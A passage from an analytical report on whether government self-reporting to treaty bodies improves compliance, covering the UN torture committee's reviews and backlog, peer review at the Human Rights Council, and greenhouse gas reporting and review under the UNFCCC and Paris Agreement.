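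A case study can show how a particular reform came about, though it can't provide an average effect. Suppose a committee tells Ruritania to make torture a crime and parliament does so the following year. If the justice ministry had finished drafting the law before the review, the committee was not the source of the idea, although it may have sped up the law's passage. If the ministry had refused for years to support such a law, then changed its mind a month after the review and copied the committee's definition of torture into the bill, the case for the committee's influence would be much stronger.

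Public statements are weaker evidence. Creamer and Simmons report that President Bachelet of Chile cited a committee when she proposed a new definition of torture in 2009. A politician may do this because the committee's recommendation changed the government's plans, but politicians also cite international experts to support things they already wanted to do. Private correspondence, successive drafts of a bill, and interviews with officials who opposed the change are more informative.

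Researchers tend to write case studies about countries that reformed after a review. Ten such cases can't show how often reviews lead to reform, because fifty other governments may have ignored the same advice. A good set of cases includes some of these failures, and ideally a country that made the same reform without any review. Case studies can also help interpret statistical results. If a study finds that reporting reduces torture, but nobody in the countries that improved can point to an official, journalist or judge who used the reports, some hidden difference between the countries becomes a more likely explanation.

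### Questions to put to a study

- Did the researchers measure reports filed, laws passed or the way officials actually behaved?
- Which states did they compare with the reporters, and why did those states not report?
- Which earlier differences between the groups did they measure, and how large would an unmeasured difference have to be to overturn the result?
- Could reporting have changed what outsiders knew, instead of what the government did? Does the result hold with a different source of data?
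- Were the two groups moving in parallel before reporting began, and did anything else change at the same time?
- How large is the estimated effect, how wide is the margin of error, and does the result depend on a few countries?
- Can anyone show how a report led to a decision in particular countries, and did the researchers also examine countries where nothing changed?

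## Human rights reports and expert committees

Creamer and Simmons (2019) tested whether self-reporting improves human rights, using the reports that governments send to the Committee against Torture. Their result was cautiously favourable, with countries that went through more reviews improving more. The value of that result depends on what a review involves and whether the committee can still hold enough of them.

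### A review from start to finish

A review traditionally starts with the government's report. The committee reads it, replies with a list of issues (written questions about gaps and doubtful claims) and then meets the government's delegation. Under a newer method, the simplified reporting procedure, the committee sends its questions first and the government's answers become the report, according to a Leiden Law Blog article on the UN's children's rights committee. The Committee against Torture sends such questions about a year before the report is due. In November 2025 it agreed on lists for six countries, including Australia, Uganda and Somalia, whose reports were due in November 2026.

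The new order partly makes up for the loose wording of Article 19. A ministry can still avoid answering a question about deaths in custody, but readers can now see that it was asked and did not answer.

Campaign groups write shadow reports and brief the committee in private before the review. So do national human rights institutions, which are official bodies that monitor rights, in most cases independently of the government. Since January 2024, these groups have been unable to join by video, although government delegations still can. The committee says this has reduced participation, according to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Concludes Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026). A campaigner from Tajikistan, for example, now has to travel to Geneva to brief the committee, while her government's officials can respond by video. She may also risk reprisals for cooperating with the committee, which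 has made one of its members responsible for dealing with such cases.

The committee then questions the delegation in public, and the UN broadcasts the session online. Members compare the government's account with what they have heard elsewhere. When Ecuador reported in 2009, for example, a local foundation for victims of violence described ill-treatment in places of detention. Its description conflicted with the government's account, and the committee pointed this out in its conclusions.

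Those conclusions, called concluding observations, are a published list of concerns and recommendations. Most legal commentators agree that they do not bind the state. Some recommendations are easier to check than others. In spring 2026 the committee told Italy to limit solitary confinement to 15 consecutive days, and anyone can see whether Italy does so. It asked Pakistan to "consider repealing or reviewing" a plan to deport Afghans, and Pakistan could say it had considered this without changing anything.

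Governments later send follow-up reports on what they have done. Fourteen did so in the year to May 2026, and the committee sent 11 governments its analysis and the points still open. If a government does nothing, the committee's main recourse is to raise the matter again at the next review, so the procedure works poorly if that review is many years away.

### Late reports and cancelled meetings

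On 1 May 2026, the torture convention had 176 parties. According to UN Geneva, 25 were late with their first report and 40 with a later one, more than a third in total. The share has hardly changed since the end of 2017, when Creamer and Simmons counted 25 and 37 among 162 parties. Somalia had the longest delay at that time, 26 years.

The committee cannot keep up even with the reports it gets. In the year to May 2026 it received 11 and reviewed eight, which left 52 waiting. At that pace, a report submitted now would wait more than six years for review.

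If every party reported every four years, as the treaty requires, the committee would receive 44 reports a year. At eight reviews a year, it sees each member about once in 22 years. Lack of money only partly explains this. The committee normally meets three times a year, and it had planned six reviews for a session that it lost in 2025. Three sessions of that size would cover 18 reports a year, so the committee could keep up with a four-year cycle only if more than half of the members failed to report.

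In 2025 the UN's cash shortage cut the human rights committees' meeting time by about 30 percent and delayed 39 reviews, according to *UN financial crisis*, a compilation by the International Service for Human Rights, a non-governmental group. For the first time, the Committee against Torture cancelled a session for lack of cash, postponing six country reviews and 30 individual complaints. It also cut its next two sessions from four weeks to three.

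The losses grew in 2026 to about 40 percent of meeting time and 51 reviews across all the committees, according to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026). When the Committee against Torture closed its spring session, it did not know whether it would meet again that year. In June the General Assembly amended a long-standing rule to ease the shortage, but severe funding problems remain, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026). The committee's next session, which was to review Moldova, Norway, Belize and Angola, was not due to open until 16 November, according to *ONU revisará a cuatro países por cumplimiento contra la tortura* (2026) from the Mexican news site Sociedad Noticias.

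Clearing the backlog of all the committees would now take almost four years, up from two in 2023. ISHR reports that the gap between reviews of the same state could reach 14 years. Delay also makes shadow reports harder to write. Groups must then cover more than four years of law and policy in a single report, according to *Beyond the UN's walls*, an article by the women's rights organisation IWRAW Asia Pacific.

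Governments are also reporting less, according to UN Geneva's (2026) summary of a statement by the UN's committee on economic and social rights. One plausible reason is that a ministry has little incentive to hurry with a report that nobody will examine for years.

Prison visits have been cut back along with the reviews. The subcommittee that inspects places of detention under the separate protocol of 2002 made only four visits in 2025, although 96 states have joined the protocol, according to Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies*. A later visit does not help someone who was detained in 2025 and has since left, whereas a committee can still read a late report the following year.

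### The effect of repeated reviews

Creamer and Simmons studied 154 parties to the torture convention between 1988 and 2014, 53 of which had completed at least three rounds of report and review. They compared states with different review histories, weighting the data to adjust for measurable differences such as income, democratic institutions, past treatment of people and how many neighbouring countries reported. They measured outcomes by a country's Fariss score two years after a review, since laws and police habits take time to change.

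This score is measured in standard deviations, which show how widely the scores for all countries and years are spread around their average of zero. If the scores followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.235 would move a country from the middle to above about 59 percent of the others.

A single review by itself raised the score by an estimated 0.150. Creamer and Simmons could barely distinguish this estimate from zero, and in some versions of their model they could not. One additional review in a continuing history of reviews raised the score by 0.235. If reviews had no effect, chance would produce a result that strong less than one time in a hundred.

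Researchers had expected repeated reviews to matter. A committee that has met a government before can ask what the government did about its earlier advice, and its recommendations become more detailed each time. Campaigners and legislators also come to expect the next review.

For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, while President Néstor Kirchner was purging the leadership of the army and police. Ukraine's rose by 0.185 over the same period, after the Orange Revolution. Creamer and Simmons call their effect of 0.235 modest, and think this makes it more believable. But it would be surprising if one more report and one more meeting in Geneva raised a country's score, on average, by nearly as much as Argentina's rose during Kirchner's purge, so some of the 0.235 may well come from something else.

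States that never reported began with better average scores than the others, but states that took part in reviews later overtook them. The link between reporting and better scores therefore isn't simply due to well-behaved states being more willing to report. The reviews still may not have caused the improvement, because a state that starts low has more room to improve, and a country emerging from military rule might have improved without any committee. The weighting accounts for past scores and recent moves towards democracy, so it should reduce this problem.

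A hidden advantage among the reviewed states could still explain part of the result. When Creamer and Simmons assumed an advantage of 0.1, the effect was only borderline significant at the 5 percent level. That is about 43 percent of the estimated effect of 0.235, and little more than half of Ukraine's gain after the Orange Revolution. An advantage of that size is quite possible, since a government that appoints an energetic justice minister, for example, might both file its reports and discipline its police. The true effect could still be positive with an advantage that large, but the data could no longer rule out zero.

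The score also covers killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention, so the study does not isolate torture. Using a broad score is defensible because the committee discusses all of these abuses with governments, but the figure of 0.235 does not show whether fewer prisoners were beaten.

In 2018 the same researchers published *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights*, a study of the women's rights convention. Creamer and Simmons later summarised it as finding that states which took part in more reviews went on to discriminate less against women. A second positive result, for a different treaty and a different outcome, makes a fluke less likely. It is weaker support than an independent study would be, because researchers who use the same approach twice can repeat a mistake.

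If most of the benefit comes from repeated reviews, a 14-year gap between them threatens that benefit. The officials who faced the committee last time will have left their posts, and nobody will feel much urgency about the next review.

### From Geneva to parliament

Creamer and Simmons think reviews work mainly by giving people inside a country something to use against their government. They looked for signs of this in shadow reports, newspapers and parliamentary debates.

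In 49 reviews between 2007 and 2014, the committee typically received more than five shadow reports for each government report. Domestic groups sent more of them than international groups did in all but two of those years. Groups wrote very little about countries with minimal torture and more about countries where it was regular. Where governments tortured systematically, local groups were much more reluctant than international ones to write anything. The frankness of the government's own report made practically no difference to how much groups wrote, which suggests that campaigners respond to a government's conduct rather than its report.

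Creamer and Simmons measured press coverage by searching the three leading newspapers in each of 15 Latin American countries. Coverage of the committee jumped in the year of a review, and papers still wrote more about the convention the following year than they had before the review. Venezuelan papers had almost ignored the committee until 2014, when they ran 25 articles about that year's review. Papers in Brazil, Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia wrote far less, largely because the committee reviewed those countries less often.

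Articles like these let readers learn what the committee had found, but they are not evidence that the police behaved differently afterwards. Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America because it has active campaign groups and a fairly free press, which make reporting more likely to have an effect. They expect much less effect in stable autocracies, where people who mobilise risk repression.

The debates in Chile, Argentina and Mexico come closer to showing influence on decisions. In May 2009, the committee told Chile to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention. President Bachelet introduced a bill that September, but it never left the lower house. Ten left-wing deputies introduced another in 2014, saying they wanted to comply with the committee's recommendations. It became law in November 2016, but only after senators had removed an article that would have ruled out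 amnesties, pardons and time limits for torture. Senators on both the left and the right objected that the article contradicted other parts of the penal code. Congress has also debated Chile's amnesty laws, which can let torturers escape punishment and were another of the committee's concerns, but has not repealed them.

In 2004 the committee advised Argentina to create a national body to inspect prisons and investigate torture. Little happened for eight years. In 2012 members of the committee's prevention subcommittee visited the country, and a senator urged colleagues to pass a bill quickly because the visitors would be back. Congress passed it that November. Creamer and Simmons count this as a success for the reporting regime, but the visit seems to have prompted Congress to act, so the case supports inspection at least as much as reporting.

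Mexico acted a little faster. In 2012 the committee criticised its laws on preventing and punishing torture. Legislators cited the criticism when they proposed reforms, and a much stronger law followed in June 2017.

Creamer and Simmons think the committee gave politicians who already wanted reform a credible set of demands to unite around, but they do not claim that it caused these laws. An opposition deputy who condemns the prisons sounds partisan, so it helps to cite ten foreign experts who agree.

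The three laws came five, seven and eight years after the recommendations, but the study measured improvement after two years, with much the same findings at three and four. If reviews worked mainly through new laws, most of the benefit should appear later than that. The cumulative design partly addresses this problem, because the gain from an early review may show up in the measurement after a later one. Reviews may also work faster in other ways, for instance by making police chiefs more cautious in the months around a hearing.

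### Whitewash and delay

Governments differ greatly in how honest their reports appear to be. *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (Creamer and Simmons, 2015) scored every report that the Committee against Torture had received. A report scored highly if it admitted shortcomings and responded to the committee's earlier criticisms. The scores could not measure accuracy, so a government that admitted minor problems and hid major ones might still have scored well.

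Democracies reported more openly than autocracies, and new democracies' reports were exceptionally good. But new democracies were much less likely than other states to report at all. Autocracies were about as likely to report as established democracies, but they often whitewashed their records.

Creamer and Simmons suggest that new democracies delay reporting because they have the most to lose. Their citizens are newly free to organise and likely to read the report closely, whereas people in an autocracy expect a whitewash and may not know the report exists. The new government therefore waits until it can cope with the consequences of an honest report.

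Another explanation is that a new government has to reorganise its ministries and start collecting statistics before it can write a useful report. Some of the evidence from 2015 supports this, since states with a national human rights institution were considerably more likely to report. Training and statisticians would help an unprepared government but would do little for a nervous one. States also reported more often when their neighbours did, so encouraging one government in a region might lead others to report.

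Whichever explanation is right, punctuality is a poor indicator of good faith under this treaty. A ranking by punctuality would place an autocracy that submits propaganda on schedule every four years above a new democracy that submits an honest report three years late.

Creamer and Simmons argue that a review can have effects even when the government's report is evasive, because the committee's questions, its conclusions and the shadow reports add what the government left out. This is persuasive for a country like Mexico, where newspapers drew attention to differences between the government's account and the shadow reports. In a country where nobody dares to write a shadow report, the committee has much less to add.

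### The case for scepticism

Many scholars have thought the reports achieve very little. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), as Creamer and Simmons summarise it, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway correctly argued that states have no incentive to police each other's compliance and that committees have few means of verifying what governments tell them.

The reply to Hathaway's objection is that pressure can come from inside a country and that shadow reports substitute for verification. This is a good answer for countries with free newspapers and brave lawyers. It is weakest where local groups stay silent because torture is systematic, which is where improvement would matter most.

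The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton wrote in 2013 that "the reports often don't seem to lead to results that matter". Creamer and Simmons describe this view as an untested informal consensus. They are right that a shared impression is weak evidence, because commentators tend to notice the recommendations that governments ignore, and an average improvement spread over many countries and years would be easy to miss.

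Case studies are harder to dismiss because they trace what happened to particular recommendations. *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (Carraro 2019) reviews several, including Jasper Krommendijk's work on established democracies. These studies generally found that governments carried out only some of the committees' recommendations, and that countries differed widely. Krommendijk concluded that international pressure helps but is not enough, and that recommendations have the most effect when domestic groups push for them.

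This conflicts less with the statistics than it seems to. Creamer and Simmons also think that domestic groups are responsible for most of the improvement, and an average gain across 154 states could include almost no gain in rich democracies. People there already have courts, newspapers and ombudsmen to tell them about police violence, so a committee in Geneva adds little. In the harshest autocracies, people may learn something new from a review but cannot act on it. By this reasoning, reviews should help most in the countries in between, but the figure of 0.235 is an average for all parties, so it cannot confirm this.

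Carraro also cites a 2001 study by Christof Heyns and Frans Viljoen, which concluded that reporting benefited only the states sincerely committed to the process. A treaty drafter could take this as a reason to concentrate on willing governments. But it could equally be a selection effect, since governments that wanted to improve might have done so without reporting.

### Review by other governments

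Since 2007, the UN's Human Rights Council has also run the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other on all their human rights obligations. The state under review writes a report, and UN staff add information from other sources. Each recommendation carries the name of the government that made it, whereas a committee of experts adopts its recommendations jointly.

Carraro compared the two systems using an online survey and 40 interviews with diplomats and committee members. Survey respondents rated how far each system achieved certain goals, and the table shows how many answered "to a large extent" or "completely".

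| Goal | Universal Periodic Review | Expert committees |
|---|---|---|
| Putting public pressure on states | A majority | Over a third |
| Helping states learn | Just over 40 percent | A narrow majority |
| Giving an accurate picture of a state's record | Half | A large majority |
| Making feasible recommendations | A small majority | A clear majority |

A majority also thought that states put strong pressure on one another through the Universal Periodic Review. Interviewees said that it is more awkward to reject a recommendation from Germany or the United States than one from a panel of experts. One said that governments with little interest in human rights treat a committee's review as academic and forget it once it ends.

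This influence comes with vague recommendations, because governments don't want to damage relations with the country they are reviewing. Of the 46,584 recommendations governments made up to May 2016, only 34 percent asked for a specific action. One interviewee thought that if the names were removed from the reviews of Finland and China, readers could tell from the expert committees' conclusions which country respected human rights more, but not from the peer reviews. Diplomats found the committees' recommendations precise but often unrealistic.

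Carraro concludes that expert committees are better for governments that want to improve and need advice, while peer review is better at pushing reluctant ones. This evidence is weaker than the statistics on the torture convention because it consists of participants' opinions. Their roles seem to influence their views. Seventy-seven percent of committee members thought the committees' recommendations were largely or completely feasible, compared with 53 percent of the diplomats who received them. Carraro relied on the interviews alone to assess whether either system changes behaviour.

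Some of the successes that interviewees named are also ambiguous. One praised North Korea's "huge progress" because it accepted more than a hundred recommendations in its second review after accepting none in its first. Accepting a recommendation requires almost nothing of a government, and it would have made no difference to North Korea's prisoners. A more substantial example is Angola, which passed a law to combat violence against women soon after a recommendation from the UN's Human Rights Committee. According to the interviewee, several people in Angola confirmed that the recommendation had led to the law.

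Peer pressure also requires a government to attend its review. CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the United States refused to take part in its own review, saying that participating would imply support for the Human Rights Council, and that the meeting moved to January. The governments best able to embarrass others may also suffer least from staying away.

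## Climate reports under the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement

Under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) and the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government estimates how much greenhouse gas its country emits. These reports consist largely of figures, whereas reports under the torture convention can avoid them. Outsiders can check the arithmetic and, increasingly, measure the gases in the air themselves. The regime has become fairly good at getting governments to report, but nobody has shown that the reports cut emissions.

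### What governments file

The oldest of these reports is the national communication, a long description of a country's emissions, policies and vulnerability to climate change. Rich countries have filed one roughly every four years since the 1990s. Developing countries filed far fewer, partly because the convention made their duty to report depend on funding from rich countries.

Rich countries file a greenhouse gas inventory, which records their emissions, by 15 April every year. Officials calculate most emissions by multiplying activity data, such as the tonnes of coal that power stations burned, by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas that each unit releases. Under the Paris rules, a tonne of methane, which comes from sources such as cattle and natural gas production, counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2).

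| Source | Activity data | Emission factor | Emissions (million tonnes of CO2 or equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10 million tonnes burned | 2.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne | 24.0 |
| Cattle | 2 million animals | 60 kg of methane per animal | 3.4 |
| Natural gas | 10 million tonnes produced | 1 percent leaks as methane | 2.8 |
| Total | | | 30.2 |

The coal figure is probably close to the truth, because power stations keep records of the coal they buy and chemists know how much carbon it contains. The leak rate is much less certain. Ruritania may have taken it from the default factors published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific panel. In that case the reported rate will stay at 1 percent however well or badly the country maintains its pipes. If the true rate is 2.3 percent, leaks come to 6.4 million tonnes and the total to 33.8 million, which is 12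 percent more than Ruritania reported in good faith.

From 2014, governments also filed shorter reports every two years. Developing countries had looser rules and a gentler review than rich ones, and many filed rarely. By 2023, China, the largest emitter, had published inventories for only a few separate years. The Paris Agreement replaced both groups' two-yearly reports with the biennial transparency report, which has mostly the same rules for all countries. The first ones were due on 31 December 2024.

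According to *Transparency Outlook* (Icmeli 2026), a presentation by the UNFCCC's staff, every transparency report must contain a greenhouse gas inventory and an account of progress towards the country's own target. Rich countries must also report the money and other help they have given. Sections on adapting to climate change and on the help that developing countries need and have received are optional. A developing country may simplify its report, for instance by covering three gases instead of seven, if it judges that it lacks the capacity for a full one.

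The Paris Agreement requires little beyond reporting. Each party chooses its own target, known as a nationally determined contribution. It must renew the target every five years and pursue policies aimed at meeting it, but missing the target is not in itself a breach. A country that promises a 30 percent cut in emissions, makes an honest attempt, achieves 10 percent and reports this on time has complied. A high compliance rate is therefore very weak evidence that the agreement is effective.

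### Experts and questions

A team of technical experts checks each transparency report against the reporting rules, considers the country's progress, suggests improvements and notes where officials need training. The rules forbid the team to judge whether a developing country needed to simplify its report, or whether a target is adequate, even if meeting it would take no effort. These reviews are supposed to be "facilitative, non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty", according to a UNFCCC text republished by EnviroNews Nigeria.

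Experts carried out 50 reviews in 2025 and had completed 84 by 10 July 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). By October, 138 parties had reported. Reviewing that many reports would take almost three years at the 2025 rate, but about two years, the length of the reporting cycle, at the faster rate of early 2026. This pace is far better than the Committee against Torture's, although a shortage of money could slow the climate reviews too.

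Other governments then question the country in a session called the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". They send written questions online, and the country later gives a presentation and answers more questions in person. In June 2026, 37 parties presented their reports. Twenty-five governments had sent 148 questions, an average of four per party, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). About half of the questions were about climate policies and targets, and a fifth were about the laws and institutions behind the reporting itself. Delegates also held 14 rounds of five-minute conversations.

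Four written questions are a limited examination of a country's entire climate policy, and most countries have not faced even those. By July, 49 parties had been through a session and 37 more were due to have one in November. That would leave 108 still waiting, and the second round is due to start at the end of 2027.

*The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, an otherwise favourable brief from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, reports that governments and campaign groups have paid much less attention to the public sessions than expected. Campaigners who don't follow a climate review can hardly use it against their government. Shadow reports, by contrast, play a large part in the torture committee's reviews.

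### A committee that cannot punish

The Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee, a group of 12 experts, contacts governments that fail to file. The treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case on its own initiative when a party has not filed a target or a mandatory report, or has skipped its question session, but not when a party has missed its target. The committee needs a government's consent to consider "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between that government's report and the rules, and in July 2026 its members were still working out what the phrase meant.

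The committee can talk to a government, help it find money and advice, recommend a plan of action, or formally state that a document is missing. It cannot fine a government or suspend its rights.

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee faced its first big test in 2025. Dunne's *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (2025) found that only 13 of the 195 parties published new targets by the deadline of 10 February. In April the committee opened 208 cases, 171 over missing targets and 37 over missing reports, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025). Of the 37 parties with missing reports, 30 had not filed an inventory. *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026), by the think tank C2ES, refers to 208 parties, but the agreement has never had that many, and some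 parties had two cases against them.

| | April 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties without a new target | 171 | 45 |
| Parties with a mandatory report missing or incomplete | 37 | 14 |
| Poorest and island states that had reported | 14 | 28 |

By July 2026, 105 of the 119 parties (88 percent) with a firm duty to report had met it. By 9 November, the number of parties with new targets had risen from 149 to 163, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from that month's climate summit.

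C2ES credits the committee with having "increased compliance significantly". The numbers did improve after the committee wrote to the late parties, but it wrote to all of them, so there is no group without letters for comparison. The annual climate summit in Brazil may also have prompted governments to submit their targets, since they would not have wanted to arrive without one. Seventy-five of the new targets arrived between October 2025 and March 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), and the summit took place during those months. The letters may still have helped, particularly with reports, which attract less attention at summits than targets do.

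Twelve parties had not answered any of the committee's letters by July 2026, despite several reminders. Members disagreed, as they had in March, about whether to name them publicly, and postponed the decision until September. Their caution seems excessive, because the UNFCCC's website already shows which reports each party has filed, and naming the twelve would add only that they had ignored the letters.

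Other late parties cited shortages of staff, money and data, reorganised ministries, political instability and armed conflict, as the managerial school would expect. Money for writing the report should be less of an obstacle than it was, since an international fund has secured financing for every developing country's first two transparency reports, according to C2ES (2025). But many governments complain that applying for such money takes so long that it delays the work.

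The 75 least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion, so the committee does not treat them as late. By July 2026, 28 of them (37 percent) had reported. These countries have fewer statisticians, which would lower their rate under any rule, so a legal duty may not explain all of the gap between 37 and 88 percent. Most of them emit so little that the world loses little information when they don't report. But the category is a crude measure of need, because it includes both Ethiopia, with well over 100 million people, and Singapore, which is richer than most of Europe and has reported anyway.

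### How Greece lost and regained its trading rights

The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, did penalise bad reporting. It set binding limits on rich countries' emissions for 2008 to 2012 and let them trade emission allowances with one another. A country could trade only if it had a reliable system for compiling its emissions inventory, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had spare allowances to sell.

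Greece had taken the inventory work away from the institute that had long done it. In 2007 expert reviewers doubted that the new arrangements would maintain the inventory's quality and referred the matter to the protocol's enforcement branch, which could impose penalties. In April 2008 the branch found Greece in breach and suspended it from emissions trading. Greece submitted a plan to fix the problem, a new team of experts visited in the autumn, and the branch restored its trading rights in November.

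The penalty was narrow, fitted the offence and ended as soon as Greece repaired its inventory system. That took seven months, which is quick by the standards of international law. Greece's new inventory team was already at work when the enforcement branch ruled, so Greece might eventually have satisfied the reviewers without a suspension. But Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania later lost the same right because of problems with their inventories, and each regained it within a year. All four had large surpluses of allowances to sell, so a suspension could cost them money.

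Penalties worked less well for excess emissions than for poor reporting. A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 percent. Canada was heading for a large excess and announced its withdrawal in 2011. Governments may leave a treaty to avoid a penalty that would cost billions, whereas a suspension they can end by hiring statisticians gives them a reason to improve their reporting.

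The Paris Agreement has a weaker version of the penalty imposed on Greece under the Kyoto Protocol. To trade emission reductions under the agreement, a government must have filed its latest required inventory, but there is no enforcement branch to suspend it, and the condition has no effect on governments that don't want to trade.

### The American gap

In 2025 the United States compiled a greenhouse gas inventory but did not file it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) missed the April deadline, the first time in nearly 30 years that it had not published the report, according to CBS News' *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse gas emissions report*. The Environmental Defense Fund then obtained the full document through a freedom of information request, as it announced in *EPA Releases U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory in Response to EDF FOIA Request*. Lack of capacity cannot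 explain the failure to file, because the government had already written the report.

The EPA then abandoned the process, according to E&E News' *EPA stopped tracking emissions so this university stepped in*. On 15 April 2026 the Center for Global Sustainability published a replacement covering 1990 to 2024, *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*. Desai, Camobreco and colleagues (2026) designed it to be comparable with the EPA's past inventories and state that it is not an official submission. They could produce it because the United States has experienced inventory specialists outside government and publishes detailed statistics on fuel, farming and industry. If a government that kept such figures secret stopped reporting, the public would have no inventory.

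The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' formal notice of withdrawal, *United States of America* (2025). It therefore owes no transparency report in December, and the compliance committee has no authority over it. But it remains a party to the UNFCCC until 27 February 2027, according to a second United Nations notice (2026), so it still had to file an inventory in April 2026.

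All parties except the poorest countries and small island states must file their second transparency reports by 31 December 2026. By 20 May, 38 parties had filed the inventories for these reports but none had filed a complete report, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026). Nearly all of the 38 already file an inventory every April, so the count is a poor guide to how many developing countries will file on time.

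The November summit in Antalya, Turkey, could have put more pressure on late governments. The draft decision encouraged parties that had not filed a first report to file it soon, and invited all parties to send the second on time. Governments failed to agree on the decision, as the UN's climate chief confirmed in Stiell (2026), *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*. The deadline still stands because an earlier decision set it.

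### Better reports and stronger ministries

Reporting has probably improved the quality of governments' climate reports. By June 2026, 91 developing countries had filed a transparency report, and more than 20 governments said their data collection, methods and quality checks had improved, according to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026). Many also found the experts' reviews useful for identifying gaps. These are governments' own accounts, and governments that receive money to improve their inventories have an incentive to report improvement.

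Romain Weikmans and Aarti Gupta suggested a more objective test in *Assessing State Compliance with Multilateral Climate Transparency Requirements* (2021). They used expert reviewers' findings to score how closely countries followed the reporting rules, so that one round of reports can be compared with the next. Researchers could score the first two rounds of transparency reports the same way. The scores would show whether reports had become more complete, but a complete inventory can still be based on the wrong leak rate.

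The evidence on capacity is mixed. Many governments told the UNFCCC that preparing their reports had led ministries to work together and made it easier to track progress towards their targets. Many also relied heavily on international consultants for technical work such as compiling the inventory. Often only a few officials understood the rules, and governments lost that knowledge when those officials changed jobs. Donors tend to pay for one report at a time, which makes it hard to employ permanent staff.

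If a country hires a foreign firm to write its report, it complies fully with its reporting obligation, but its officials may learn almost nothing. Treaty drafters who want reporting to build capacity should therefore look at who compiles the second and third reports, and fund officials' salaries as well as the reports themselves.

### Inventories and the air

Scientists can estimate emissions without relying on a government's figures. They measure gases with instruments on towers, aircraft and satellites, and use wind models to work out where the gases came from. This is verification in the strict sense, and it is how scientists discovered emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys the ozone layer.

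The method is least useful for CO2 from fuel, because plants and soils absorb and release so much CO2 that they obscure the signal. Fuel records are usually good enough to make up for this. The method is more useful for methane, because the inventories are often weak and the measurements are fairly strong.

In *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (2018), Ramón Alvarez and colleagues combined measurements at industrial sites with aircraft surveys. They estimated that the American oil and gas industry leaked 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, or 2.3 percent of the country's gas production, which was about 60 percent more than the EPA's inventory showed. *US Oil and Gas System Emissions from Nearly One Million Aerial Site Measurements* (2024), by Evan Sherwin and colleagues, found emissions about three times the government's estimate across six producing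 regions. Much of the difference comes from a small number of very large leaks, often from faulty equipment, that average emission factors tend to miss.

The Environmental Defense Fund, where Alvarez works, called the withheld 2025 edition of the American inventory "highly detailed and transparent", and reviewers had examined earlier editions for years. An inventory can evidently follow the rules, explain its methods and still be badly wrong about methane, because expert reviewers mainly check whether a government has applied the approved methods properly.

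The problem extends beyond the United States. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that the energy industry emitted about 70 percent more methane worldwide than governments had reported. *Comparing National Greenhouse Gas Budgets Reported in UNFCCC Inventories against Atmospheric Inversions* (Zhu Deng and colleagues, 2022) found signs of underreporting by oil and gas producers in Central Asia and around the Persian Gulf.

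Governments also sometimes overstate their emissions. Daniel Say and colleagues (2016) compared British measurements with the national inventory and concluded that Britain had overestimated its emissions of HFC-134a, a coolant used in car air conditioners. This error made Britain's record look worse, so a wish to look good does not explain it.

Some gaps between government reports and scientists' estimates come from different definitions. Governments may count all the carbon absorbed by forests they class as managed, including growth that would have happened without them. Scientists using global models usually attribute less of it to human action. Giacomo Grassi and colleagues found in 2018 that this difference largely explained a gap of about 4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly a tenth of the world's emissions. The governments had followed the reporting rules, so better measurement would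 not resolve the difference.

Britain and Switzerland voluntarily publish comparisons between their inventories and atmospheric measurements, but the Paris rules do not require them. Requiring such comparisons for methane from large oil and gas producers would be a sensible reform. Experience with a UN Environment Programme scheme, which alerts governments and companies to large methane leaks seen by satellite, suggests that this would not be enough by itself. The programme said in 2024 that only 1 percent of its alerts had received a response, and the figure rose to 12 percent in 2025.

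### Emissions and ambition

No published study isolates the effect of climate reporting on emissions. Almost every country belongs to the regime, so researchers have few non-members to compare with members. The countries that report least are mostly poor or at war, so their emissions would have changed differently from other countries' even if they had reported more. The first transparency reports are also only two years old, which is too recent to show their effect on long-lived sources of emissions such as power stations, which can run for forty years.

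Global warming projections can't settle whether reporting produces compliance. Expected warming by 2100 has fallen from well over 4°C to about 2.6°C, assuming governments carry out their current pledges, and Stiell credits UN cooperation for the drop. That claim covers all of climate diplomacy, of which reporting is a small part, and it gives little weight to the falling price of solar panels. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C under current policies and describes overall progress as essentially stalled for five years. The stall began before the first transparency reports, so it is not evidence that they failed, though they have not ended it.

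The order in which experts review countries might offer a better test. If reviews change policy, countries reviewed in 2025 should adopt new measures sooner than those still waiting for a review. But countries that file early tend to get early reviews, and they may be the keenest on climate policy. The comparison would be convincing only among countries that filed at about the same time.

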